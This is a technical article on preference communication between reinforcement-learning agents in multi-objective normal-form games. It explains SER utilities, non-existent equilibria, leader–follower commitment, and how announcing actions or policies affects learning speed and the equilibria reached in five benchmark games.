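# Sharing preferences over future strategies between reinforcement-learning agents: protocols and their effects on learning speed

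## Two learning agents, several objectives and a public commitment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a program) improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by the payoffs from its actions. When two such agents learn side by side, each agent's payoff depends on what the other does, and each keeps changing its behaviour while the other works out a response. Preference communication is one way to ease this problem. Before a round of play, one agent announces what it is inclined to do, the other adapts to the announcement, and then both act. They swap roles in the next round.

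Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, turned the idea into four protocols and tested them on small games. One agent, the leader, makes an announcement, and the other, the follower, responds. Depending on the protocol, the leader announces either its next action or its whole policy (game theorists say "strategy"), which is the probability with which it plays each action. The leader must then keep to what it announced. Röpke and colleagues expected that taking turns as leader would help the agents coordinate and learn faster.

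In its message, the leader tells the follower how it will play but doesn't reveal its utility function, the private rule it uses to decide how much an outcome is worth. Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020) explain in *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* that this restriction is realistic because players may all know a game's payoffs without knowing how much the others value them, and an agent may even find it hard to put numbers on its own utility.

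### Payoffs that are lists of numbers

The protocols operate in multi-objective normal-form games. Each player has a finite set of actions, all players choose simultaneously, and every combination of actions gives each player a list of numbers, one for each objective. The game has no changing state, so every repetition starts from the same position. Röpke and colleagues motivate the setting with delivery trucks that must divide packages among themselves while each tries to minimize its delivery time, costs and carbon emissions.

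An agent ranks such lists with a utility function u, which turns each list into one number. The usual assumption is that u never falls when one objective improves and the others stay the same. The simplest example is a weighted sum, but many reasonable preferences are non-linear. With a non-linear u, once anybody randomises, it matters whether the agent averages the lists and then applies u, or applies u to each list and then averages the results.

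Under scalarised expected returns (SER), the agent averages the payoff lists and applies u to the result, u(E[p]). The alternative is to apply u to each outcome and average the utilities, E[u(p)]. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a commuter who values speed and comfort equally and has the utility p₁ · p₂. One day's trip yields (0, 2) and the next day's yields (2, 0). Each trip has a utility of 0, so E[u(p)] is 0. The average payoff is (1, 1), so u(E[p]) is 1.

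A commuter with the utility p₁² + p₂² has the opposite preference, because each trip is worth 4 and the average trip only 2. Under SER, mixing these two outcomes therefore benefits an agent with the product utility and hurts an agent with the squared one. Most of what follows depends on this difference.

The right order depends on the use. In *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) recommend SER when agents play many times and the average payoff determines how well off they are, and averaged utilities when a single play matters. They also proved that the two orders agree whenever the utility functions are linear.

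### Why a stable pair of policies may not exist

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game with single-number payoffs has at least one, if players may randomise. This guarantee also holds for agents that average their utilities, because replacing each payoff list with its utility gives an ordinary game.

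The guarantee fails under SER with non-linear utilities, as Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues proved with a game called the (im)balancing act. Player 1's utility is u₁ = p₁² + p₂² and player 2's is u₂ = p₁ · p₂, so player 1 prefers lopsided payoffs and player 2 prefers even ones. A version with only two actions, left (L) and right (R), shows the problem. It is Game 2 of the benchmark described below. Both players receive the same payoff list, and each cell shows this list with its utility to player 1 and then to player 2.

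| Game 2 | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | (4, 0); 16 and 0 | (2, 2); 8 and 4 |
| **Player 1: R** | (2, 2); 8 and 4 | (0, 4); 16 and 0 |

Let player 1 play L with probability x and player 2 play L with probability y. The average payoff list is then (2 + d, 2 − d), where d = 2x + 2y − 2 measures the imbalance. Substituting this into the utilities gives 8 + 2d² for player 1 and 4 − d² for player 2. Player 2's best response to any x is y = 1 − x, which makes d zero. But player 1 can always make |d| at least 1, by playing L if player 2 plays L at least half the time and R otherwise. At least one player can therefore always gain by changing policy.

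If the players averaged their utilities instead, they could both toss a fair coin and neither would gain by doing anything else. Under SER, the same coin tosses give player 1 the list (2, 2), worth 8, while always playing L gives it (3, 1), worth 10. Ordinary game theory relies on players being willing to randomise among equally good actions. Here L and R are equally good for player 1, but mixing them gives it a lower utility than playing either one.

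Later work mapped out when equilibria come back. In their 2021 paper on vectorial payoffs, Röpke and colleagues proved that a Nash equilibrium exists under SER if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave, which means that

u(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ min{u(x), u(y)} for every λ between 0 and 1.

A utility is quasiconcave if a blend of two payoff lists is never worth less than the worse of the two. The proof treats each mixed policy as a single action in a larger game with infinitely many actions. Average payoffs are linear in a player's own policy, so the utility is also quasiconcave in that policy, and an existing theorem about such games guarantees an equilibrium. Agents with such utilities prefer a middling return on all objectives to an extreme return on one. Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2023) note in *A Study of Nash Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* that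 researchers have considered this a suitable description of human preferences.

Player 2's product utility meets the condition as long as payoffs are not negative. Player 1's utility fails it because (2, 0) and (0, 2) are each worth 4, while their average, (1, 1), is worth only 2. An equilibrium can also fail to exist when both players use player 1's utility, p₁² + p₂², as another game in the 2021 paper shows.

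Another solution changes the policies and leaves the utilities unchanged. Röpke, Groenland and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games*, let a player randomise over mixed policies, first drawing a policy and then drawing an action from it. The player calculates the utility of the average payoff for each policy it might draw, then averages those utilities. An equilibrium then exists for any continuous utility functions. However, this approach brings back some averaging of utilities, so it does not suit an agent that cares strictly about its long-run average payoff. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, found that in games with many states, too, an equilibrium always exists when agents average utilities but may not exist under SER.

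### What changes when one agent commits

The protocols borrow their structure from Stackelberg games, in which a leader publicly commits to a policy and a follower then chooses its own. In a leadership equilibrium (or Stackelberg equilibrium), the leader makes the best commitment it can, given that the follower will play its best response, and the follower plays that response.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a small example with single-number payoffs. If the follower plays A, the leader gets 2 from playing A and 1 from playing B. If the follower plays B, the leader gets 4 from A and 3 from B, so A is always better for the leader. The follower gets 1 for matching the leader's action and 0 otherwise. If both choose at once, the leader plays A, the follower matches, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to a fair coin toss between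 A and B, the follower is indifferent. Under the standard convention that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, it plays B and the leader averages 3.5. In ordinary two-player games, a leader that can commit to a mixed policy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

With several objectives, it also matters whether the leader may commit to a mixture of actions or only to a single action. Röpke and colleagues illustrate leadership equilibrium with a game in which both players have the utility function p₁² + p₂². If the leader commits to A, the follower answers A and the leader receives (2, 0), a utility of 4. If it commits to B, the follower answers B and the leader receives (0, 1), a utility of 1. They give A as the leader's best commitment, but this holds only if the leader must commit to a single action. If it commits to playing A and B with equal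 probability, the follower is indifferent. If the follower then answers A, the leader's average payoff is the mean of (2, 0) and (3, 0), which is (2.5, 0) and gives a utility of 6.25.

A leadership equilibrium can also exist where no Nash equilibrium does, as in Game 2. Leading is not an advantage in that game. If player 1 leads, player 2 cancels any imbalance and player 1 gets 8, the lowest utility the game can give it. If player 2 leads, its best commitment is a fair coin toss, which limits the imbalance to 1 and secures a utility of 3, compared with the 4 it gets as follower. If player 2 had to commit to a single action, player 1 would copy it and player 2 would get 0.

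### How the agents learn

All the protocols build on one actor-critic learning algorithm, which Zhang, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020) adapted to these games in *Opponent Modelling for Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*. The actor is the agent's policy, and the critic is a table of the rewards the agent's actions have produced so far.

The policy rests on one adjustable number θ for each action. A softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

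π(aᵢ) = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

All the θ start at zero, so the agent begins by playing every action equally often. After each play it observes its payoff list p and moves its estimate for the action it took, Q(a), a small step towards it:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[p − Q(a)]

Q(a) is itself a list, with one estimate for each objective, and it starts at zero as well. With a learning rate α of 0.01 and an unchanging payoff, the estimate covers about 63 per cent of the distance to the true value in the first hundred plays of that action. The agent then works out the utility of its current policy,

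J(θ) = u(Σₐ π(a)Q(a)),

and shifts θ a small step in the direction that raises J most steeply. The sum inside the brackets is the average payoff list that the agent expects, so J is exactly the SER criterion.

Differentiating shows what the step does. Write q for the expected list Σₐ π(a)Q(a). The slope of J with respect to θᵢ is

π(aᵢ) · ∇u(q) · (Q(aᵢ) − q).

An action becomes more likely if its payoffs differ from the current average in a direction that increases utility from that average. An action that would be mediocre on its own can therefore become more likely because it makes up for what the rest of the policy lacks.

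The agents need explicitly random policies here. Rădulescu and colleagues' work on opponent modelling notes that under SER, the best response may have to be random even if the opponent's policy never changes. In Game 2, if player 1 tosses a coin, player 2's only best response is to toss a coin too. Earlier learners in this line of work estimated action values and mostly played the action that looked best, and they needed a separate optimisation program at every step to find the right mixture.

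Without messages, each agent is an independent learner that keeps values only for its own actions and treats the other agent as part of the environment. Because the other agent is also learning, that environment keeps changing, and the convergence proofs for single-agent learning no longer apply. Röpke and colleagues use this method because it tends to work in practice, and they leave open which games it can be proved to converge in.

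### The five benchmark games

Every experiment in the communication study uses the same five games, with u₁ = p₁² + p₂² for player 1 and u₂ = p₁ · p₂ for player 2. As in Game 2, both players always receive the same payoff list and differ only in how they value it.

Game 1 is the original (im)balancing act, with a middle action M between L and R. The payoff at (L, L) is (4, 0), and each step that either player takes from L towards R moves one unit from p₁ to p₂, until (R, R) pays (0, 4). Game 1 has no Nash equilibrium, for the same reason as Game 2. Game 3 removes R, so player 2 can no longer restore the balance when player 1 plays L.

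| Game 3 | Player 2: L | Player 2: M |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | (4, 0); 16 and 0 | (3, 1); 10 and 3 |
| **Player 1: M** | (3, 1); 10 and 3 | (2, 2); 8 and 4 |

Its only equilibrium is (L, M), where player 1 plays L and player 2 plays M. Game 4 has two equilibria in single actions. Player 1 prefers (L, L) and player 2 prefers (M, M).

| Game 4 | Player 2: L | Player 2: M |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | (4, 1); 17 and 4 | (1, 1.5); 3.25 and 1.5 |
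| **Player 1: M** | (3, 1); 10 and 3 | (3, 2); 13 and 6 |

Game 5 adds an action R to this conflict and has three equilibria in single actions. (L, L) and (M, M) have the same payoffs as in Game 4, while (R, R) has payoffs of (1.5, 3), which give utilities of 11.25 and 4.5. Player 2 prefers (R, R) to (L, L), but both players would be better off at (M, M). Zhang and colleagues used an earlier version in which (L, M) had payoffs of (1, 2). There, (L, L) is not quite an equilibrium, because player 2 can raise its utility from 4 to about 4.08 by playing M one time in six. Röpke and colleagues adjusted the payoffs to make the equilibria exact.

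Each experiment consists of 5,000 plays of a game, and the published curves are averages over 100 independent trials. The learning rates for the values and the policy are both 0.01 unless a protocol uses different ones. At every step, Röpke and colleagues simulated 100 further plays with the current policies to estimate each agent's SER and how often it chose each action. They also recorded which pairs of actions the agents played in the last tenth of each run.

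### Learning without messages

Without messages, the average utility of both agents settles to a stable level in all five games, with little spread between trials. In Games 3, 4 and 5, this happens because the agents mostly find an equilibrium. Games 1 and 2 have no equilibrium, and the agents keep changing their policies. One agent shifts its policy to exploit the other, the other shifts to counter it, and after a number of plays both return to where they began. Trials go through these cycles at different times, so averaging over a hundred of them produces flat utility curves. The changes are visible in the action probabilities, which vary widely from trial to trial. Late in the runs, the agents most often play (L, R) and (R, L), the even outcomes with payoffs of (2, 2), which Röpke and colleagues regard as a compromise.

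Game 3 shows a weakness of independent learning. In several trials, player 1 never learned the full value of L and stayed with an inferior action. (The study calls this action R, but Game 3 does not contain R, so it must be M.) An agent rarely updates its estimate for an action it rarely tries, and since all estimates start at zero, the estimate for a neglected action stays low.

In Game 4 the agents usually end at (M, M), the equilibrium that player 2 prefers, largely because of the starting conditions. Both agents begin by playing L and M equally often, so player 1's action L yields (2.5, 1.25) on average and M yields (3, 1.5). Under player 1's utility function, L is worth 7.81 and M is worth 11.25, so player 1 drifts towards M. L would become the better choice only if player 2 chose L more than about 69 per cent of the time.

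Player 2 has no reason to go that far. When player 1 mixes its actions evenly, L and M are worth 3.5 each to player 2, and an even mixture of them is worth 3.78, the most it can get. Once the agents have learned these values, the slope of player 2's objective at the starting policy is zero, so its policy stays the same while player 1's changes. When player 1 plays mostly M, player 2's best response is also M, which is worth 6 against 3 for L. Reaching player 1's favourite outcome, worth 17, would have required both agents to move towards L together.

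Röpke and colleagues suggest a further cause, that agents find unbalanced payoffs such as (4, 1) harder to learn because balanced ones look better early on. Their evidence is Game 5, where player 2 initially prefers L (against an evenly mixing opponent, L is worth 3.56 to it, M 3.33 and R 3). The agents reach (L, L) more often there than in Game 4, but still less often than (M, M). However, player 1 initially prefers M in Game 5 too, at 8.22 against 6.81 for L, so the comparison does not separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their earlier form of the game. With learning rates of 0.05 and 3,000 plays, agents that did not model each other ended at (M, M) about 65 per cent of the time and at (L, L) about 26 per cent.

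At a learning rate of 0.01, agents in Game 5 generally avoid the trap at (R, R). When Röpke and colleagues raised the rate, the agents ended up there more often because they settled before they had explored enough. Raising the learning rate is a risky way to make these agents learn faster, and a protocol that speeds them up by other means would still have to keep them away from (R, R).

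## The leader announces its next action

The simplest message a leader can send is the action it is about to play. In the protocol that Röpke and colleagues call cooperative action communication, the leader draws this action from the same policy it would have used without any message, rather than choosing it for its effect on the follower. The only difference is that the follower learns the action in time to react.

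### One round of play

Each agent keeps a joint-action value table, with an entry Q(a, a′) for every pair of its own action a and the other agent's action a′. Each entry is an estimated payoff list and starts at zero. The policy is the same softmax over the numbers θ that the independent learners use. A round then has five steps:

1. The leader draws an action m from its policy and announces it.
2. The follower looks up the column of its table for m, which holds its estimates for each of its own actions against m. It calculates J(θ) = u(Σₐ π(a)Q(a, m)) and shifts θ one small step in the direction that raises J.
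3. The leader plays m, and the follower draws an action from its updated policy.
4. Both agents observe the payoff list and each other's actions. Each moves its estimate for that pair of actions a small step towards the payoff it received.
5. Each agent shifts its θ again, this time using the column for the action the other agent has just played.

The agents swap roles for the next round.

The follower therefore changes its policy twice each round and the leader only once. Röpke and colleagues describe the follower's update before play as anticipation and its update after play as an adjustment to what happened. The benchmark games have no noise, but the researchers suspect that this combination will matter more in noisy games, where a single payoff can be far from the average.

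The joint-action table also keeps an agent's estimates valid when the other agent changes its policy, because each entry estimates the fixed payoff for one pair of actions. An independent learner's estimate for an action goes out of date after such a change, because it combines the payoffs received against everything the other agent happened to play. However, the joint-action table is larger, with nine entries instead of three in a three-action game, so the agent updates each entry less often. The leader must also be able to see what the follower played, which Röpke and colleagues allow because they assume that the agents aim to cooperate.

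The procedure resembles iterated best response, in which players take turns switching to their best response while the other player's policy stays fixed. Here, the follower takes only a small step towards a best response, and it responds to a single action rather than a whole policy. Iterated best response can cycle forever, and Röpke and colleagues note that their protocol is not guaranteed to converge either.

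### One policy for both roles

Each agent draws both its announcements as leader and its actions as follower from a single policy. Röpke and colleagues impose this rule to make the agents cooperate. They argue that in an ordinary game with single-number payoffs, a leader can always play its part of a Nash equilibrium, and the follower can then do no better than play the other part. In a game without an equilibrium, the leader lacks this option, and a follower that can work out a separate best response to each announcement can exploit whatever the leader commits to.

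Using one policy both to lead and to follow limits how far an agent can exploit the other's announcements, because what it learns as follower also changes what it announces as leader. In Game 2, for example, suppose player 2 leads and announces L. Player 1, which prefers lopsided payoffs, shifts its policy towards L. When player 1 leads in the next round, it is therefore more likely to announce L. If it does, player 2 shifts towards R, which would restore an even payoff.

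Röpke and colleagues point out that the cooperation comes from the rules of the protocol, and that the game itself remains non-cooperative because each agent has its own utility function. Neither agent takes the other's utility into account when it updates its policy.

The leader also does not learn to take advantage of announcing first. After each round, it works out which of its own actions would have been best against the follower's action, as if the follower would have played that action regardless of the announcement. It never learns that announcing L makes the follower more likely to play L. In Game 4, player 1 could secure a utility of 17 by always announcing L to a follower that plays its best response, but it cannot discover this under the protocol. This differs greatly from a Stackelberg game, where the leader considers how the follower will respond when choosing its commitment.

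In an earlier workshop paper, *Communication Strategies in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, Röpke, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) gave another reason for trying commitments. They acknowledged that announcing an action can be a bad idea, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the other player would always win. But they thought that when agents do not know each other's utility functions, commitments might help them learn about those functions and reach an acceptable compromise sooner. The protocol supports this only indirectly, because neither agent stores any estimate of the other's utility. The follower learns from a message only which column of its own table applies in the current round.

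### What a commitment changes in Game 4

In Game 4, player 1 prefers the equilibrium (L, L) and player 2 prefers (M, M). Without messages, player 2 initially has no reason to favor L or M, because each is worth 3.5 to it when player 1 chooses its actions with equal probability.

Suppose player 1 leads and announces L. For player 2, answering L yields (4, 1), worth 4, and answering M yields (1, 1.5), worth 1.5. Player 2 therefore shifts its policy towards L.

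The shift is small. Assume that player 2 has fully learned these payoffs and still plays both actions equally often. Its expected payoff list against L is (2.5, 1.25), and its product utility rises there at rates of 1.25 and 2.5 for the two objectives. The slope of its objective with respect to the θ for L is

½ · (1.25 · 1.5 − 2.5 · 0.25) = 0.625.

With a learning rate of 0.01, one step raises the probability of L from 0.5 to about 0.503. About 120 such steps would bring it to 0.75. The follower is therefore far from a best response in any single round, and announcements affect its behaviour only as they accumulate.

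An announcement of M pushes player 2 towards M, slightly harder than an announcement of L pushes it towards L. M is then worth 6 to player 2 and L only 3, and the slope for L is −0.75. If player 1 announces both actions equally often, the pushes nearly cancel, slightly favouring M. The outcome can therefore depend on chance in the early rounds. If player 1 announces L more often than M, player 2 drifts towards L, which makes L more valuable to player 1, and both can end up at (L, L).

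### How much faster the agents learned

In the three games with equilibria, the agents' average utilities rise faster towards their final levels than without messages. Röpke and colleagues call this speed-up moderate and attribute it to the follower's early update, which can move the follower towards the equilibrium sooner. However, the follower also takes an extra learning step in every round.

Their evidence is the shape of curves averaged over 100 trials. Neither their article nor the master's thesis it partly draws on, Röpke's *Communication in Multi-Objective Games* (2021), gives the number of plays the agents needed to converge. The closest figure is Röpke's remark in the thesis that 1,000 to 1,500 plays were enough in its experiments, which used a learning rate of 0.05. That range covers agents with and without messages, so it does not measure the difference between them.

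In the workshop paper, Röpke and colleagues observed that agents with messages seemed to converge at around the same time as agents without them, but needed less time once they had begun to learn the best policy. This would mean that the learning curve starts to rise later and then rises faster. The later article concludes from its steeper curves that the agents reach their final policies sooner. Without a count of plays, it is hard to tell how much sooner, or whether the different learning rates (0.05 in the workshop paper and 0.01 in the article) explain the difference between the two accounts.

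In Games 1 and 2, which have no equilibrium for the agents to reach sooner, announcements instead keep the agents' average utilities closer to their final levels early in learning. In the workshop paper, these levels in Game 1 are about 8 for player 1 and 4 for player 2, the same as without messages. Röpke and colleagues think the agents quickly learn not to depart from the compromise outcomes, (L, R) and (R, L), because the follower can exploit any commitment. Player 2 has the most to lose, since player 1 can copy its announced action and leave it with nothing.

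This explanation does not fit well with the single-policy rule, which is meant to limit exploitation, or with the follower's small step. A simpler possibility is that the follower's additional step corrects an imbalance before it grows. The learning rates in the thesis also shrink during each run, which is another reason for the agents to stabilise in these games. Röpke notes that this makes them settle on a compromise that neither truly prefers.

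### Where the agents settled

Late in learning, outcomes are mostly the same with and without messages. The table gives the share of plays that Röpke and colleagues recorded at each equilibrium in the last tenth of the runs, at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Game and equilibrium | Without messages (per cent) | With announced actions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Game 3, (L, M) | 97 | 97 |
| Game 4, (L, L) | 5 | 24 |
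| Game 4, (M, M) | 95 | 76 |
| Game 5, (L, L) | 16 | 19 |
| Game 5, (M, M) | 78 | 77 |
| Game 5, (R, R) | 6 | 4 |

Game 4 is the exception. The agents reached player 1's preferred equilibrium, (L, L), almost five times as often as before, although the more balanced (M, M) was still about three times as common as (L, L). A settled trial stays at one equilibrium nearly all the time, so the (L, L) shares correspond to roughly 5 trials out of 100 before and 24 now, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

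The share of (L, L) rose similarly in the thesis, from 15 to 36 per cent, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a payoff of (1, 2) instead of (1, 1.5) at (L, M). An increase of about 20 trials in 100 in both studies suggests a real effect, although Röpke attributed the differences from the baseline to statistical noise.

Röpke and colleagues suggest that the agents coordinate better because player 2 can respond to player 1's commitments to L. Commitments to M have the opposite effect, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The joint-action table also weakens player 1's early drift towards M. At the starting policies, with fully learned values, an independent player 1 has a slope of −0.86 for L. With a joint-action table, its slope is 1.75 when player 2 plays L and −2.44 when player 2 plays M, an average of −0.34. This drift is less than half as strong on average, and its direction in any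 one round depends on player 2's action. More trials can then move towards (L, L).

The pull weakens because player 1 calculates a separate utility against each of player 2's actions, and its steps average these utilities over many rounds. An independent learner averages the payoff lists first and then calculates the utility. Agents in this protocol therefore don't follow the SER criterion exactly, although Röpke and colleagues still measure their success by it.

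In Game 1, too, the compromise outcomes (L, R) and (R, L) remained the most common, and Röpke and colleagues see little difference from the baseline. However, Player 1 played the middle action M in about 28 per cent of the late plays, compared with 12 per cent without messages. Player 2 spread its actions almost evenly in those plays, so the average payoff list was still close to (2, 2).

### The risk of settling too early

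In the earlier experiments, messages had a drawback in Game 5. At a learning rate of 0.05, the agents played (R, R), the equilibrium that is worse for both than (M, M), in about 11 per cent of late plays with messages and 4 per cent without. Both the thesis and the workshop paper report this result.

Röpke attributes it to the follower's two updates per round. At the start, the leader's policy is close to uniform, so its announcements are practically random. The follower nevertheless adapts to each announcement twice, once on receiving it and again after the round. If the leader happens to announce R too often, both agents can settle on (R, R) before they have properly tried the alternatives.

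In the article's experiments, at a learning rate of 0.01, the share of (R, R) fell slightly, from 6 to 4 per cent. Röpke and colleagues had also changed some of the payoffs, but the changes made (R, R) itself more attractive to both players, so the lower learning rate is the likelier reason that the agents avoided it.

A lower learning rate makes the trap less likely but does not remove its cause. The workshop paper describes the drawback as intrinsic to the protocol, because the immediate update that causes the trap is also the only way an announced action can affect what the follower does.

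## The leader announces its whole policy

An announced action reveals little about the policy behind it. A leader that always plays L can send the same message as one that plays L 51 per cent of the time, and early in learning, when policies are close to even, the message depends mostly on chance. In cooperative policy communication, Röpke and colleagues have the leader send its full list of action probabilities instead. They expected this to give the follower a better idea of what the leader currently prefers, without requiring the leader to reveal its exact move.

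### One round of play

The agents keep the joint-action value table from action communication, and each again uses a single policy for leading and following. Each agent also stores the last policy it received, π′, which starts out even over the other agent's actions. A round has five steps:

1. The leader sends its current policy.
2. The follower stores this policy as π′. For each of its own actions a, it averages the table over the leader's actions, Σₐ′ π′(a′)Q(a, a′), which gives the payoff list it can expect from a. It then calculates J(θ) = u(Σₐ π(a) Σₐ′ π′(a′)Q(a, a′)) and shifts θ one small step in the direction that raises J.
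3. The leader draws an action from the policy it announced, and the follower draws one from its updated policy.
4. Both agents observe the payoff list and each other's actions, and each moves its estimate for that pair of actions a small step towards the payoff.
5. Both agents take another step on J, using their stored π′.

They then swap roles. The leader updates using slightly old information, because it received its π′ in the previous round and the other agent has taken two steps since. At a learning rate of 0.01, two steps change a policy very little.

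With policy messages, the agents also use the SER criterion again. Each agent averages the payoff lists over the other agent's whole policy, then applies its utility function. If the agent's table is accurate and π′ is up to date, J equals the SER of its current policy.

### A worked step in Game 3

Suppose player 1 leads in Game 3 and announces that it plays L with probability 0.7 and M with probability 0.3. Player 2 has learned all the payoffs and still plays both actions equally often. Its two actions then have these expected payoffs:

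- L gives 0.7 · (4, 0) + 0.3 · (3, 1) = (3.7, 0.3), worth 1.11.
- M gives 0.7 · (3, 1) + 0.3 · (2, 2) = (2.7, 1.3), worth 3.51.

Player 2's even policy gives the midpoint, (3.2, 0.8). From there, its product utility rises at rates of 0.8 for the first objective and 3.2 for the second. The slope with respect to the θ for M is therefore

½ · [0.8 · (2.7 − 3.2) + 3.2 · (1.3 − 0.8)] = 0.6.

One step raises the probability of M from 0.5 to 0.503. If player 2 had assumed the leader was mixing evenly, the slope would have been 0.5 and the new probability 0.5025. The message changes only the size of the step, because M is the better action for player 2 whatever the leader does.

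Announcing actions instead of the policy would give player 2 the same slope towards M on average. The slope is 0.75 when the leader announces L and 0.25 when it announces M. A leader that plays L 70 per cent of the time also announces it 70 per cent of the time, so the average is 0.7 · 0.75 + 0.3 · 0.25 = 0.6. With a policy message, player 2 gets this average slope every time.

The same holds for both players in Games 1, 2 and 3, once they know the payoffs. In these games, switching actions changes the payoff list by the same amount whatever the other player does. Both utility functions are quadratic, so each one's average slope is exactly its slope at the average payoff. For any given pair of policies, the two kinds of message therefore differ only in how much randomness they add. In Games 4 and 5, the effect of switching depends on what the other player does, and the two kinds of message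 also produce different average pushes.

### What the agents learned

The learning curves resemble those for action communication. In the three games with equilibria, Röpke and colleagues found that average utilities rise more steeply with messages than without. In Games 1 and 2, utilities also stay closer to their final levels early on. The evidence is again the shape of averaged curves, and the researchers did not report how many plays the agents needed to learn.

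Röpke's thesis gives the share of late plays at each equilibrium for all three conditions, at a learning rate of 0.05 and with the earlier payoffs for Games 4 and 5.

| Game and equilibrium | Without messages (per cent) | Announced actions (per cent) | Announced policies (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 3, (L, M) | 84 | 82 | 88 |
| Game 4, (L, L) | 15 | 36 | 16 |
| Game 4, (M, M) | 82 | 57 | 81 |
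| Game 5, (L, L) | 26 | 30 | 32 |
| Game 5, (M, M) | 65 | 54 | 58 |
| Game 5, (R, R) | 4 | 11 | 7 |

The difference is clearest in Game 4, where announcing actions more than doubled the share of (L, L), player 1's favourite, while announcing policies left it where it was without messages. The later article reports the same pattern at a learning rate of 0.01. Röpke and colleagues' explanation is that agents can coordinate on a particular pair of actions more easily when one of them names an action than when it sends a list of probabilities.

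The slopes suggest another cause, which is that player 1 heads for (M, M) about as strongly with announced policies as it does without messages. In Game 4, announced actions weaken player 1's early drift towards M, changing the slope for L from −0.86 to an average of −0.34. With announced policies, the slope is −0.86 again, because player 1 averages the payoff lists first, as an independent learner in effect does. The payoffs in the thesis show the same pattern, with slopes of −0.69 for announced policies and −0.13 for announced actions.

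Player 2, however, gets no less encouragement to play L. If player 1 plays L with probability x and player 2 still mixes evenly, player 2's slope for L is x(1 − x)/4 larger with a policy message than its average with announced actions. Röpke and colleagues' explanation could still account for part of the difference, because single announcements push player 2 strongly towards or away from L, and a lucky run of Ls could lead both agents to (L, L). But the change in player 1's drift is enough to predict that policy messages would bring the shares back towards the baseline.

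### Avoiding the worse equilibrium

At the higher learning rate, more trials in Game 5 ended at (R, R) when the leader announced actions. (R, R) is a dominated equilibrium, so both agents would be better off at another one. Röpke argues that announcing the whole policy removes this drawback. To the follower, an announced action looks like a policy that always plays that action, even when the leader chose it almost at random. If the leader sends its action probabilities instead, the follower can also see how undecided the leader is.

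The payoffs used in the thesis confirm this. If player 1 announces R while player 2 mixes evenly, player 2's slope for R is 0.22. If player 1 instead announces an even mix of all three actions, the slope is −0.15, and player 2 moves away from R. Announcements of L and M also move player 2 away from R, so the danger with announced actions is an unlucky early run of Rs. Policy messages prevent such a run from misleading the follower, although the leader's policy can still drift towards R for other reasons.

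The measured improvement is less certain. With policy messages, the share of (R, R) was 7 per cent in the thesis and about 5.5 per cent in Röpke and colleagues' workshop paper. Both figures fall between those for the other two conditions. Each share comes from 100 trials, and most trials settle at one equilibrium, so a difference of three or four percentage points reflects only a few trials. Both sets of runs show the expected effect, but neither is large enough to show whether policy messages remove the problem or only reduce it.

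### Hiding the move or coordinating on it

Röpke and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two kinds of message. A leader that announces its policy keeps its exact move hidden, which matters in a game such as rock-paper-scissors. But the agents coordinate less precisely on particular pairs of actions, so they may find it harder to avoid outcomes that are bad for both. The researchers expect the choice of message to matter more in other kinds of games than in their five benchmarks.

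One of the example games in their article shows how much utility the agents can lose when the leader announces only its probabilities instead of each action. Both players receive (10, 2) if both play A, (2, 10) if both play B, and (0, 0) otherwise, and both have the utility function p₁ · p₂. Suppose the leader mixes A and B equally. If it announces each action and the follower matches it, the average payoff is (6, 6), which gives a utility of 36. If it announces only the probabilities, the follower cannot tell which action is coming, and its best response is to mix equally as well. Their actions then match only half the time, so the average payoff is (3, 3) and the utility is 9. If both always played A, the utility would be 20.

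Hiding the move protects the leader only if the policy itself is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader that announces an even mixture gives the follower no advantage. If it instead announces that it will play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the follower can always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

In games with several objectives, committing to even the safest mixed strategy can leave the leader worse off than not committing. *Commitment and Cyclic Strategies in Multi-Objective Games* (Röpke, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the leader receives two payoffs, each either −1 or 1. The leader's action sets the first and the follower's action sets the second. The leader's utility from payoffs p₁ and p₂ is p₁ · p₂ − p₂², and the follower values every outcome equally.

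Without commitment, every Nash equilibrium of this game gives the leader at least 0, because the leader can give its first payoff the same sign as the average of its second. If the leader must commit first, a hostile follower can choose the opposite sign. Suppose the leader plays its second action with probability ½ + δ, so that its first payoff averages 2δ. The follower can then hold the leader's utility to −1 − 2|δ|, so the leader does best by playing both actions with equal probability, which gives it −1. In 100 runs of 1,500 plays, a learning leader settled on this even mix and ended up with less than it would get in any Nash equilibrium.

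The experiment shows a worst case, in which the follower deliberately minimised the leader's utility. To do this, the follower had to know the leader's utility function, which preference communication keeps private. The leader's utility can also fall when its second payoff rises, although utility is usually assumed not to fall when a payoff rises. Röpke and colleagues do not settle whether a mixed commitment can harm the leader as much when that assumption holds.

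### What caused the faster learning

Both cooperative protocols speed up learning by a similar amount, but they differ from the baseline in more than their messages. The agents also take more learning steps, use a different value table and see what the other agent played.

An independent learner updates its policy once per play. Under either protocol, an agent updates once when it leads and twice when it follows, so it makes three updates for every two by an independent learner. Over 5,000 plays, each agent makes 7,500 updates instead of 5,000. If the updates were otherwise the same, the agents would reach any given policy in two-thirds as many plays, even if the messages contained no useful information.

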